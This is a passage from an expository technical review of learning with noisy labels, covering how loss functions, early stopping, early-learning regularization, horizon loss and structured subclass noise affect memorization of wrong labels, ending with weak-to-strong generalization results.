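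There is also a case in which fitting wrong labels does almost no harm. In *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, Chatterji and Long (2020) let the dimension exceed roughly n² log n and allowed an opponent to corrupt a small constant fraction η of the labels. They analyzed the boundary that gradient descent approaches in the limit, which fits every training label with the largest possible margin. Its disagreement with new labels, which are also noisy, is at most

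η + exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/d)

where ‖μ‖ is the distance of each cluster's center from the origin and c is a constant. If the centers are far enough apart, the second term almost vanishes, and what remains is the noise in the test labels themselves. The model uses the many irrelevant dimensions to fit the wrong labels, and these dimensions have little effect on new points.

One step in Chatterji and Long's proof shows that, with the exponential loss, no example's loss at the final boundary exceeds any other's by more than a constant factor. This loss is a close relative of cross-entropy, and under it an example's loss equals its weight in the gradient. Wrong labels can't gain unlimited weight at that boundary, because the model can fit them too. The result is compatible with Buna and colleagues' lower bound, which is about n/d and so becomes negligible when d is as large as n². Chatterji and Long also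 need the centers to move apart slowly as the dataset grows, while Buna and colleagues keep the overlap fixed.

### The same labels under other losses

How the wrong labels' share of the gradient grows depends on the loss function. Let m be the model's score multiplied by the training label (+1 or −1), so that m is positive when the prediction agrees with the label and negative when it doesn't. An example's weight in the gradient is the steepness of the loss at m. The table assumes that 20% of the labels are wrong and that the model gives the true class the same score on every example. Under cross-entropy, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 62% for the true class, and a score of 2.94 to 95%.

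| Loss | Formula | Weight of an example | Wrong labels' share at score 0.5 | Share at score 2.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 1/(1 + e^m) | 29% | 83% |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 if m < 1, otherwise 0 | 20% | 100% |
| Squared | (1 − m)²/2 | size of 1 − m | 43% | 34% |
| Absolute error | 1 − p, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) | p(1 − p) | 20% | 20% |
| Linear ("unhinged") | 1 − m | 1 | 20% | 20% |

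With hinge loss, the mislabeled examples' share of the gradient stays at 20% until the correctly labeled examples reach a score of 1, then jumps to 100% because the correctly labeled examples stop contributing. A high share doesn't necessarily mean a bad classifier, though, and Talwar's guarantee for linear classifiers concerns hinge loss. With squared loss, the share also reaches 100% at a score of 1, but the loss penalizes correct predictions with higher scores, so the correctly labeled examples contribute to the gradient again and pull the score back down.

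For each of the last two losses, the loss at m and the loss at −m always add up to the same number, so the loss is equally steep at both points. A correct label that the model predicts confidently therefore has the same weight as a wrong label that it contradicts equally confidently, and the wrong labels' share remains 20%. Researchers call such losses symmetric. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) introduced the linear loss as a hinge loss without the cutoff at zero, hence the name "unhinged". *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) proved that a version of it is essentially the only convex symmetric loss for any number of classes, provided that the loss treats all classes alike and never rises with the score of the labeled class.

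The two symmetric losses reach the same share in opposite ways. Lemire Paquin and colleagues explain that linear loss keeps the weight of correctly predicted examples high, whereas absolute error reduces the weight of examples the model gets wrong. Under absolute error, all the weights shrink as the model becomes confident, which can make learning very slow.

With more classes, absolute error even lowers the share. If a ten-class model gives the true class 95% and spreads the rest evenly, a wrong label has a probability of only about 0.6%, and 20% wrong labels have about 3% of the weight. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2019), in *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels and a 56-layer network. They also tried a modified version of absolute error that gives uncertain examples up to about seven times the weight of confident ones:

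| Loss | Wrong labels fitted | Correct labels fitted | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 75.0% | 96.2% | 63.3% |
| Absolute error | 8.1% | 74.3% | 66.9% |
| Modified absolute error | 6.5% | 93.1% | 81.5% |

Absolute error almost eliminated memorization, but accuracy rose by less than 4 percentage points because the network also failed to learn a quarter of the correct labels. With the modified loss, the network learned most of them, and accuracy rose by 18 points. Since only the loss changed, these results support the weighting account in a deep network. They also suggest that the share alone can't predict accuracy, because the correct labels need enough total weight for the model to learn from them.

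*Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels* (Akhtar, Akarsh J. and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea, replacing cross-entropy with a loss whose gradient vanishes when the model confidently contradicts a label. On image datasets with some classes much rarer than others and 20% or 40% of labels wrong, the method had an average error of 70.0%, counting each class equally, compared with 72.3% for the best competing method. The improvement is small, and the method also changes how the network arranges its internal features, so the loss may not account for all of it.

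The linear loss also helps explain why early stopping works. Cross-entropy is almost linear near a score of zero, and Lemire Paquin and colleagues note that its linear approximation there is the unhinged loss, for any number of classes. A model that starts with scores near zero therefore gives right and wrong labels almost equal weight at first. Stopping early keeps the scores near this linear range, and so does a strong penalty on the length of θ. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that such a penalty makes most standard convex losses robust to random label flips. Wu and colleagues found that the two methods give similar solutions. At matching settings, their θs differ in direction by at most 45 degrees and in length by a factor of less than 3.5.

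Under linear loss, the gradient does not depend on θ. Each example adds a fixed vector, so with a constant step size the final model is the same regardless of the order of the examples. This removes both the recency effect and the growth in the wrong labels' share of the gradient. For two round clusters of equal size, linear loss also gives a nearly ideal classifier, because the sum of the signed inputs points along v and, on average, random label flips shorten that sum without changing its direction.

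### Why fixed weights can fail on clean data

For other data, fixed weights can be disastrous. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, constructed a dataset in two dimensions with no wrong labels, on which linear loss does no better than guessing. It has three distinct inputs, all with the label +1. In one version of the example, the data are:

| Input | Fraction of the data | Score under linear loss |
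|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 25% | 0.288 |
| (0.05, 0.999) | 25% | 0.214 |
| (0.05, −0.1) | 50% | −0.006 |

A classifier with θ = (1, 0) gives all three inputs a positive score and makes no errors. But linear loss moves θ in the direction of the average input, which is about (0.288, 0.200). A classifier with θ in that direction gives a negative score to the third input, which makes up half of the data. More training makes θ longer without turning it, so the error stays at 50%. Random label flips wouldn't make the error worse on average, so the loss is still robust to noise under van Rooyen and colleagues' definition, which only requires the classifier to be as accurate with noise as without it.

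Cross-entropy would solve this problem through the same mechanism that makes it vulnerable to wrong labels. As θ grows, the first two inputs lose weight because the model already classifies them correctly. The third gains weight until θ turns far enough to classify it correctly. A correct label on a difficult input and a wrong label both produce a large difference between prediction and label, so a loss that depends only on this difference weights both in the same way. Reducing the weight of every label that disagrees with the model's prediction protects the model from wrong labels, but it can also prevent the model from learning rare or difficult cases.

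Cross-entropy can still fail on such data. Long and Servedio proved in 2010 that for every standard convex loss that falls to zero as the score grows, and every rate of random label flips below one half, there is a clean, separable dataset of three points on which adding the flips leads to 50% error. The theorem applies to cross-entropy but not to linear loss, because linear loss can become negative without limit. Linear loss has often given reasonable accuracy on natural data, which Long and Servedio attribute to its similarity to a simple classifier that models each class as a round Gaussian cluster.

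### Early-learning regularization

A method that distinguishes difficult labels from wrong ones needs information beyond the current prediction and the label. Liu and colleagues take it from the model's own earlier predictions. For each training example i, they keep a target tᵢ, a running average of the class probabilities that the model has given it:

tᵢ ← βtᵢ + (1 − β)pᵢ

They then add a term to the cross-entropy that rewards agreement between the current probabilities and this target:

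L = cross-entropy + (λ/n) Σ log(1 − pᵢ·tᵢ)

Here pᵢ·tᵢ is the sum over classes of the prediction times the target, and λ sets the strength of the term. The logarithm becomes more negative as the prediction and target agree more closely, so minimizing L pushes the model toward its targets. If the model predicted the true class early on, the extra term keeps favoring that class even when the label is wrong.

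In the gradient, the difference p − y becomes p − y + λg, where for class c

g_c = p_c / (1 − p·t) × Σₖ (tₖ − t_c) pₖ

Suppose a two-class model gives the true class a probability of 0.9, and its target for that class is 0.8. Then g is about −0.21 for the true class, and at λ = 3, the value Liu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 with evenly spread noise, the extra term is −0.62. This reduces a wrong label's push against the true class from 0.90 to 0.28 and increases a correct label's push toward it from 0.10 to 0.72. If 20% of the labels are wrong, their share of the gradient falls from 69% to about 9%. If the target were also 0.9, the extra term would outweigh the wrong label's push and move the model toward the true class.

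On CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise spread evenly over the classes, a ResNet-34 reached 81.9% test accuracy with cross-entropy and 89.2% with early-learning regularization. Adding a learning rate that repeatedly falls and restarts raised this to 91.4%. The gain from regularization was larger with 80% noise, from 53.8% to 73.9%. It was smaller, from 69.1% to 72.9%, on Clothing1M, a set of a million shopping photographs in which real-world errors make an estimated 38.5% of the labels wrong.

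The exact form of the extra term matters. Liu and colleagues also tried the more common Kullback–Leibler penalty, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, but it only delayed memorization. Its gradient depends on p − t, and because the running average t lags behind the current prediction p, the penalty tends to push a confident correct prediction back down. Averaging the target also matters, since accuracy fell to 38% in the supplement's experiments with 60% noise when the researchers used the latest prediction instead.

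These experiments are better evidence for the mechanism than a falling accuracy curve, because Liu and colleagues changed the labels' weights in the gradient and memorization largely disappeared. But the method raises the weight of correct labels and also lowers that of wrong ones, so some of the benefit may come from learning more from the correct labels. Their main comparison also has no cross-entropy network with early stopping, so it doesn't show how much of the gain stopping sooner would have achieved. And since the regularizer acts throughout training, the gain can't be attributed to the late epochs alone. The method also relies on the early predictions being right. If a model at first consistently assigns a difficult, correctly labeled example to the wrong class, the target favors that class and the regularizer works against the correct label.

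## Neural networks on randomly flipped labels: clean examples first, wrong ones later

Liu and colleagues' theorem covers a linear classifier, whose input features stay fixed during training. A network with hidden units can change how it transforms its inputs as it learns, so their proof doesn't carry over. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) proved in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* that a network with one hidden layer can learn the clean labels while its weights stay close to their random starting values, but that fitting even one wrong label can require moving the weights far from those values.

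### A short move for clean labels and a long one for wrong labels

In Li and colleagues' model, the data form K tight clusters of similar size. Every input is a vector of length 1 within a distance ε of its cluster's center, and all inputs in a cluster have the same true class. A class can include several clusters, so a straight line may not separate the classes. For example, clusters at the top and bottom of a circle could form one class and clusters at the left and right another. Each class's label is a number between −1 and 1, and the labels of different classes differ by at least δ. Up to a fraction ρ of the labels in each cluster may be wrong. Within that limit, the errors can be random flips, if these are rare enough, or chosen by an adversary.

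In a cluster of five almost identical inputs whose true label is 1, suppose one is wrongly labeled −1. The average label is 0.6, which leaves a remainder of 0.4 for each of the four correct labels and −1.6 for the wrong one. Full-batch gradient descent on squared loss learns the average much faster than the remainder. Because the inputs are so similar, a change in the weights that raises one output raises the others too. To fit the remainder, the network must separate one output from the other four, and very few changes in the weights do that.

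Suppose all outputs start at 0, and each step removes 10% of the remaining error in the average but only 0.01% of the error in the remainder. After 50 steps, the network's output is about 0.6 for all five points. This is positive, so the network assigns even the mislabeled point to its true class. The output for that point falls below zero only after about 4,700 steps.

In this example, the wrong label's share of the gradient rises, but only to 50%. Under squared loss, an example's weight is the distance between the network's output and the label. All five weights start at 1, so the wrong label's share is 20%. After 50 steps, the correct labels have a weight of about 0.4 each and the wrong one has 1.6. Its share then stays at 50% while the network slowly memorizes the wrong label.

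Li and colleagues generalize this with the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every training output with respect to every weight. Each step multiplies the error along a direction with singular value s by about 1 − ηs², where η is the step size. Data in K clusters produce about K large singular values and many small ones. The clean part of the error lies along the directions with large singular values, and most of the label corruption lies along those with small ones.

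Their early-stopping theorem applies if the clusters are tight enough, the hidden layer is wide enough and ρ is at most δ/8. After a certain number of steps, the network assigns every point in every cluster to its true class, including the mislabeled training points. If the cluster centers are well spread out, the number of steps is at most proportional to K and doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. The required width doesn't depend on it either. By the stopping time, the weights have moved a distance of order √K.

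The theorem allows up to 25% wrong labels per cluster for two classes labeled −1 and 1, where δ is 2. With ten classes equally spaced over the same range, δ is 2/9 and the limit falls below 3%. The limit is this low partly because the network has a single output, so a few errors can pull a cluster's average toward a neighboring class's label. Practical classifiers have a separate output for each class and tolerate far more noise.

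A second theorem by Li and colleagues shows that the weights must move far from their initial values to fit the wrong labels. If two inputs are 0.01 apart and have the labels −1 and 1, a network that fits both must have a slope of at least 200 between them. A randomly initialized network has a moderate slope, which can become steep only if the weights move far. The distance they must move is at least of order δ/ε, which is at least of order K² under the early-stopping theorem's condition on cluster tightness. For ten clusters, ignoring constants, that is 100, compared with about 3 for the clean labels.

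This lower bound is on distance rather than time, and the Jacobian argument explains why moving that far is slow. The early-stopping theorem doesn't give a practical stopping rule, because the right time to stop depends on the positions of the cluster centers, which a practitioner doesn't know.

### Tests on digits and photographs

Li and colleagues trained a four-layer network on 50,000 MNIST digits and assigned random labels to up to half of them, which makes up to about 45% of the labels wrong. After 200 epochs, the network fitted nearly all its training labels and did badly on new digits. When they stopped training early, it predicted the true labels of close to 100% of the training images. In a smaller experiment with 3,000 digits, the weights moved farther from their starting point to fit the training labels when more labels were corrupted, as the theory predicts.

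Another test of the method used a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 photographs. With random labels on 30% of the images and early stopping, the losses of the clean and corrupted examples formed two nearly separate groups. At 50%, the groups overlapped. The assumption about the Jacobian also held reasonably well. For 10,000 images of airplanes and automobiles, only 10 to 20 of its singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest, both before and after training.

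Baygorrea and Gomes followed the mislabeled images themselves. They trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST for 200 epochs, spreading the wrong labels evenly over the nine other digits. The numbers are averages over ten runs:

| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | Final test accuracy | Mislabeled images given their true label at epoch 5 | Epoch at which half the wrong labels are memorized |
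|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 109 | 98.5% | – | – |
| 20% | 97.3% | 6 | 85.5% | 96.3% | 18 |
| 40% | 96.5% | 5 | 65.9% | 95.7% | 20 |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4 | 43.0% | 93.8% | 21 |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3 | 20.0% | 82.8% | 23 |

This is direct evidence that the network learned from clean examples before it memorized wrong labels. At epoch 5, it gave most mislabeled images their true label and had memorized at most 3% of the wrong labels. The first row is a control, showing that 200 epochs of training did almost no harm when the labels were correct. With wrong labels, final accuracy was close to the share of correct labels, roughly as if the network had given each test image the label of one similar training image.

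The late epochs therefore made this network worse by 12 percentage points at the lowest noise level and 66 at the highest. However, the wrong labels were present from the first epoch, so this isn't a test of data order.

### A race between signal and memorization

Li and colleagues analyze a network whose weights stay close to their starting values, so it behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) object in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* that this leaves out feature learning, which is much of what practical networks do. They analyze a small convolutional network without this restriction.

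Each input in their model has two patches. One contains the signal, which is a fixed vector μ for one class and −μ for the other. The other patch contains random static unrelated to the class. Each training label flips with a constant probability below one half. The network applies the same filters to both patches, and the filters are trained by full-batch gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss.

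Han and colleagues write each filter as its starting value plus some amount of the signal and some amount of each training example's static. Let a be the average amount of signal in the filters that favor a class, and bᵢ the average amount of example i's static in the filters that favor its training label. The network's score in favor of that label is then approximately

a + bᵢ if the label is correct, and bᵢ − a if it is wrong.

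The network therefore predicts a wrong label once bᵢ overtakes a.

All the examples affect how fast the network learns the signal, but only example i pushes it toward its own static. The size of a push depends on the squared length of the patch, so the ratio between the two speeds is roughly

n‖μ‖² / (σ²d)

where n is the number of examples, d the number of dimensions in a patch and σ the standard deviation of the static. Han and colleagues assume that this ratio stays constant as the dataset grows. They also need d to be larger than about n², a strong signal and small starting weights.

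Under these assumptions, training provably has two stages. In Stage I, no example's weight in the gradient falls below a fixed constant, so the correctly labeled majority determines the direction. By the end of this stage, a exceeds every bᵢ, and the network fits every correct label and assigns every mislabeled example to its true class. A loss threshold of log 2 (about 0.69) then separates the two groups perfectly. This supports the common practice of finding wrong labels by looking for examples with high losses.

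In Stage II, the correct labels lose weight, as in the linear model. Each step changes a in proportion to the total weight of the correct labels minus that of the wrong ones, counting only the examples that activate the filter. The signal a therefore starts to shrink when the wrong labels' gradient share among those examples passes one half. Han and colleagues prove that a can't fall to zero, because the correct labels regain weight as it shrinks. Meanwhile, the network keeps memorizing static. By the time the training loss is close to zero, bᵢ has overtaken a for a constant fraction of the dataset, and the network predicts the wrong labels for those examples.

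The theorem also covers test error, which is close to zero at the end of Stage I. After the loss has converged, it is at least half the flip rate, or at least 10% if a fifth of the labels are wrong. Without label flips, test error stays low to the end of training if the signal is strong enough.

Han and colleagues show that the network fits wrong labels late in training, but the harm this causes depends on an unusual test set. Each test input contains static from a randomly chosen training example, with fresh static added, to imitate backgrounds that recur in real images. Static from a mislabeled example pulls the network toward that example's wrong label. This causes an error only if the test input has the same true class as the mislabeled example, which happens half the time. With entirely fresh static, memorization should do much less harm, because new static in so many dimensions is nearly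 perpendicular to everything the network has memorized.

The synthetic experiment used 100 examples, a 10% flip rate, and a value of 20 for the ratio above. The network's accuracy on the wrong labels first dropped to zero and then rose, as the theory predicts. A deeper network, VGG, followed the same pattern on CIFAR-10's airplanes and automobiles with 20% of labels flipped, and eventually fitted all the wrong labels. An attribution method, which estimates how much each pixel contributes to a prediction, highlighted wings and car outlines at epochs 1 and 41, but at epochs 81 and 121 it highlighted scattered areas of the background. Throughout training, test accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on clean labels, so the late epochs didn't cause all the harm.

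Li et al. and Han et al. proved their theorems for networks in which gradient descent trains only one layer of weights. Depth may matter, since Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found that large, deep image classifiers don't benefit from early stopping.

### What the order depends on

Both proofs assume that training uses the same examples repeatedly. Xu, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Learning with Noisily Labeled Data*, considered the first epoch separately, when the network hasn't yet seen the label of the next example. If that label is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average squared loss for an output f is

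½·½(f − 1)² + ½·½(f + 1)² = ½f² + ½

On average, a random label only pulls the output toward zero, like a penalty on large predictions. If a fraction r of the labels are random and the rest are correct, the best output is (1 − r) times the true label. With 40% random labels, that is 0.6 or −0.6, which still gives the right class.

Xu and colleagues go further in their theorem, claiming that the loss on clean labels approaches zero during the first epoch. This can't be right in general, because the same proof would also force all the outputs toward zero. The averaging argument doesn't need the theorem, and it explains why repetition matters. From the second epoch on, a wrong label is a fixed target the network has already trained on, so its effect no longer averages out. Wrong labels can't gain influence in this way during a single pass through the data.

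A network fits clean examples first only if it can quickly find a pattern they share. In the arithmetic tasks of *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, networks memorized the training answers early and learned the rule much later, so at first correct sums were no easier to fit than wrong ones. Full-batch training even fit the wrong answers slightly earlier. The proposed explanation is that correct and wrong answers pull the weights in partly conflicting directions, and when wrong answers are few, each of them gains more from the combined step than each correct one does.

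The same work reports this reversed order on MNIST, but the evidence there is weak. With 5% wrong labels, a three-layer network matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and only 2.9% of the correct ones after one epoch. But a network that is wrong 97.1% of the time would match about 10.8% of the wrong labels by chance. By the second epoch, it matched 46.3% of the correct labels and 6.5% of the wrong ones, again close to the rate expected by chance. Chance can't explain the arithmetic result this way, because those tasks had 113 possible answers.

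### Giving up on wrong labels near the end

Osband (2026), in *Planning to Learn*, measured the probability that a small network gave to the flipped labels of MNIST digits when 30% of the training labels were wrong. This probability first dipped, then rose later in training as the network memorized the flipped labels. A small gradient step on a single example raises the probability of that example's label, so the dip must come from training on the other examples, which changes the same weights.

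Osband's method reduces this late memorization by changing the loss as training runs out. Let p be the probability that the model gives to an example's training label, and z = log(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds. Cross-entropy gives the example a weight of 1 − p. Osband's horizon loss multiplies this by a second factor:

weight = (1 − p) / (1 + e^(−(z + H)))

H estimates how much the log-odds could still rise during the rest of training. It equals a constant times the sum of the remaining step sizes, so it shrinks to zero by the end. When H is large, the second factor is close to 1 and the loss behaves like cross-entropy. When H is 0, the weight is p(1 − p), as with absolute error.

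| Probability of the training label | Cross-entropy | H = 5 | H = 1 | H = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Under cross-entropy, a label with a probability of 1% has about twice the weight of one at 50%. At H = 1, it has about a fourteenth of the weight of one at 50%. Osband calls examples that the model can't learn in the remaining time "lost causes". These include mislabeled examples for which the network confidently predicts another class near the end of training.

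With a constant learning rate and no added noise, the horizon loss reduced test error on MNIST from 2.7% to 2.5%. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, it reduced error on ImageNet from 32.6% to 30.4%. The benefit grew with label noise. Across the noise levels Osband tested, the reduction was 3.3 to 7.3 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 0.1 to 2.7 points on MNIST.

Using absolute error from the beginning was much less successful. On ImageNet without added noise, ResNet-50 learned almost nothing this way and had an error of 95.7%. On MNIST, absolute error was worse than cross-entropy with clean labels but better once at least 20% of the labels were wrong, and the horizon loss had a lower error than either at every noise level.

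Osband also compared shrinking, constant and growing values of H with the same average. This is close to a test of timing, because it varies when the loss downweights unlikely labels. On MNIST, only shrinking H consistently improved on cross-entropy, which suggests that the benefit comes from downweighting these labels late in training, not just from giving them less weight overall.

The horizon loss ignores correct labels of difficult images as well as wrong labels, and it improved accuracy even without added noise, so the gain can't all come from ignoring wrong labels. Osband chose the constant in H using test accuracy, which probably makes the results look slightly too good. But the constant was the same at every noise level, so tuning probably doesn't explain why the gains grew with noise. Osband's theorems don't settle where the gain comes from, because they cover a simplified model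 in which examples share no weights.

The gain also depends on the learning-rate schedule. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet without added noise, it fell from 2.2 percentage points to about 0.6 when the learning rate decayed toward zero. A likely reason is that small final steps already limit how much the network can change late in training, whatever the loss.

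## Structured labeling errors that networks learn early

Early stopping, early-learning regularization and the horizon loss all rely on the network predicting the true class of a mislabeled example before it memorizes the wrong label. This usually happens when labels are flipped at random. But human annotators and automatic labelers tend to make the same mistake on similar inputs, and a network can learn a consistent mistake as quickly as it learns a correct pattern.

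### When most of a subclass has the same wrong label

In *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2023) relabeled every CIFAR-10 picture of an airplane on the ground as "automobile". This made only 2.7% of all labels wrong, and 73% of the airplanes kept their correct label. Yet an 18-layer network learned the wrong labels at the start of training, so early stopping couldn't separate them from the correct ones, as it could when wrong labels were spread randomly over the dataset.

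A subclass here is a group of examples within a class that share distinctive features, such as airplanes on the ground. Label noise is subclass-dominant if the most common label in at least one subclass is wrong. For example, an inexperienced annotator might label most pictures of Sphynx cats, which have no whiskers, as dogs.

Bai and colleagues explain the early learning by saying that the mislabeled examples dominate the gradient. This can't be true of the whole dataset's gradient, since 2.7% of the labels start with about 2.7% of the weight. It is true of the part that determines how the network classifies the subclass. Suppose a group of nearly identical inputs belongs to one of two classes, and the network starts by giving each class 50%. Cross-entropy moves the probability of the wrong class toward the fraction of wrong labels in the group:

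| Wrong labels in the group | Probability of the wrong class, start → after learning the group's average | Wrong labels' share of the group's gradient, start → after |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% → 20% | 20% → 50% |
| 90% | 50% → 90% | 90% → 50% |

When 20% of the labels are wrong, the network learns the correct labels first and memorizes the wrong ones later. When 90% are wrong, it predicts the wrong class from the beginning, and the wrong labels have less influence on training because the network already fits them. The few correct labels have the high losses, and the network can fit them only by memorizing them. Li and colleagues' early-stopping theorem excludes this case by limiting the fraction of wrong labels in every cluster.

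Methods that keep only the examples a network fits early can make structured label noise worse. In Clothing1M, a dataset of shopping photographs, Bai and colleagues found a cluster of leather jackets in which 313 labels were wrong and 23 were right. Selecting examples by early stopping removed the 23 correctly labeled examples, which raised the cluster's noise rate from 93% to nearly 100%.

A larger test used CIFAR-100, whose images have 20 broad classes with five subclasses each. In every broad class, it moved some or all of one subclass's labels to the next class, so that whales, for example, were labeled as fish instead of aquatic mammals. Early stopping worked when a small fraction of the subclass's labels were wrong, but once more than half were, the number of wrong labels the network memorized rose rapidly. The problem was worse in varied classes, such as insects, than in uniform ones,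 such as trees, where mislabeled images stand out.

They then compared different kinds of noise at the same overall rate of 20%, which for subclass-dominant noise means relabeling the entire subclass:

| Noise | Best test accuracy during training | Accuracy after retraining the final layer on clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Spread evenly over the other classes | 72.3% | 73.4% |
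| Dependent on the image | 72.4% | 76.5% |
| Random images moved to the next class | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| One subclass moved to the next class | 68.5% | 81.7% |

The last two rows have the same number of errors and the same wrong classes, and differ only in which images are mislabeled. Concentrating the errors in one subclass lowered accuracy by another 5 percentage points, to 68.5%. That is about 80% of the clean result, as one would expect if the network misclassified the relabeled fifth of the images and did as well as before on the rest.

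The second accuracy column shows how useful each network's internal features are. After 300 epochs on the noisy labels, the researchers froze everything except the final layer and retrained that layer on clean labels. The network with subclass-dominant noise, which had made the worst predictions, now had the best accuracy of any network trained on noise, probably because it could fit the errors with a feature that all whales share. Random errors force a network to find something unique about each mislabeled image, and such features are useless on new images.

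Bai and colleagues use these features in a method called NoiseCluster. They train for 80 epochs, much longer than early stopping would allow, and then group the images in each labeled class by the similarity of their features. They assume that the largest group has correct labels and give each smaller group the label of the class whose images are closest to it. With 12% noise, this raised accuracy from 70.4% to 80.2%, while the best competing method reached 72.6%. With 20% noise, accuracy rose from 65.2% to 72.7%.

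NoiseCluster worked poorly with features from epoch 20, well with features from epochs 50 to 100, and slightly less well by epoch 200. So for this kind of noise, the network made the wrong predictions early, and further training on the same wrong labels improved its features for a long time. The method still needs the mislabeled images to look different from the class they were wrongly assigned to. It scored 75.5% on Clothing1M, against 74.8% for the best competitor, but this result doesn't test long training because the network was pretrained and training stopped early.

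### Mislabeled examples that resemble the wrong class

Some wrong labels are easy to learn even when the rest of their subclass has correct labels. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2023), in *Late Stopping*, recorded when a network first predicted each example's given label for several epochs in a row. On CIFAR-10 with 40% evenly spread noise, about 96% of the first 15,000 examples it learned had correct labels, and about 96% of the last 15,000 had wrong ones. Networks usually learn correct labels first, but about 660 of those first 15,000 examples had wrong labels.

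Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, studied the wrong labels that a network learns early. They used CIFAR-10 with 40% image-dependent label noise, which made 20,000 labels wrong and left 30,000 correct. After one training run, they sorted the mislabeled images by when the network had learned them and split them into five groups of 4,000. They then trained new networks, each on all the correctly labeled images plus one of these groups.

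The group learned earliest reduced test accuracy the most, and groups learned later did less damage. CIFAR-100 gave similar results. If fitting wrong labels late were the main source of harm, the last group should have done the most damage. The experiment doesn't test data order, though, because the groups differed only in which images they contained.

A second experiment showed that the order wasn't an accident of the first training run. The researchers trained a network on the 30,000 correctly labeled images, then continued training it with one of the noisy groups added. Even this network learned the earliest group fastest.

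The network learns these wrong labels early because its features place many of the images close to the wrong class. For each mislabeled image, the researchers divided its distance from the center of the wrong class by its distance from the center of its true class, using the network's features at epoch 10. A ratio below 1 means that the image is closer to the wrong class. The median ratio was 0.83 for mislabeled easy examples and 3.92 for other mislabeled images. Of the easy examples, 54% were closer to the wrong class, compared with 5% of the others. One of the easy examples was an airplane photographed against the sea and labeled "ship", which is also what a network would predict if it had learned little more than that ships appear on water.

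The researchers also used influence functions, which estimate how much a single training example raises or lowers the loss on clean validation images. The average harm was 4.96 for the 4,000 earliest-learned wrong labels and 3.01 for the 4,000 latest-learned ones. Easy examples with correct labels scored −2.22, where a negative score means a benefit. The late-learned wrong labels were therefore still harmful, but about 40% less so per example than the early-learned ones.

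Their method, Early Cutting, uses a later version of the network to check the examples that an earlier version learned first. "Later" here means the point at which the network begins to overfit, not the end of training. By then it has learned finer distinctions and may recognize the airplane. Early Cutting removes an early-learned example if it meets all three of these conditions:

- Its loss is in the top 10%, so the later network disagrees with the label.
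- The later network's confidence in its own prediction is in the top 20%.
- The loss is among the 20% least sensitive to small changes in the image.

The researchers repeat the selection three times and train a final network on the remaining examples. On CIFAR-10 with 40% image-dependent noise, this gave 90.8% accuracy, compared with 82.8% for ordinary training and 89.7% for the best competing method. The full procedure also trains two networks that learn from each other, so the gain can't be attributed to the cutting step alone.

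In a simpler comparison that isolates that step, removing 300 more examples, 91% of them mislabeled, raised accuracy from 83.1% to 84.3%, a large gain for so few labels. But when the mislabeled examples in each class all had the label of one other class, fewer than half of the 161 removed examples were mislabeled, and accuracy rose by about as much. Removing wrong labels may therefore not explain the whole improvement. Yuan and colleagues tested only images, and they warn that the method could discard correct labels from rare classes.

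### Learning from a weaker model's labels

When one model labels the training data for another, its errors follow from the inputs and are at least partly predictable. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used this arrangement as a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small language model on true labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on the results. Their main measure was the fraction of the performance gap recovered:

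(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the accuracy that the larger model reaches with true labels. If the supervisor has 70% accuracy, the student 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half. In reward modeling, where the task is to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth.

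Students also learned some of their supervisors' errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. No example had repeated by then, so the student must have been learning the supervisor's mistakes as a pattern that also applied to new inputs, rather than memorizing individual labels. Random errors average out in a single pass through the data, for the reason Xu and colleagues give, but predictable errors like these don't.

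Stopping training at the best point, as measured against the true labels, increased the recovered gap by about 5 percentage points in reward modeling and 15 on the language tasks. The true labels wouldn't be available in practice, and stopping when agreement with the supervisor's labels was highest gained only about 5 of those 15 points.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, even though they had more capacity to copy them. But Bai and colleagues found that image networks with better pretraining memorized subclass-dominant errors faster, so stronger models don't always resist labeling errors better.

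Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of error while holding the supervisor's accuracy fixed. They trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal features for science questions. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, the student could reproduce its errors exactly and was barely more accurate than the supervisor. When they replaced those errors with an equal number of random flips, the student was much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to the reproducible errors, the student recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy because it filtered out the flips but still learned the reproducible errors.

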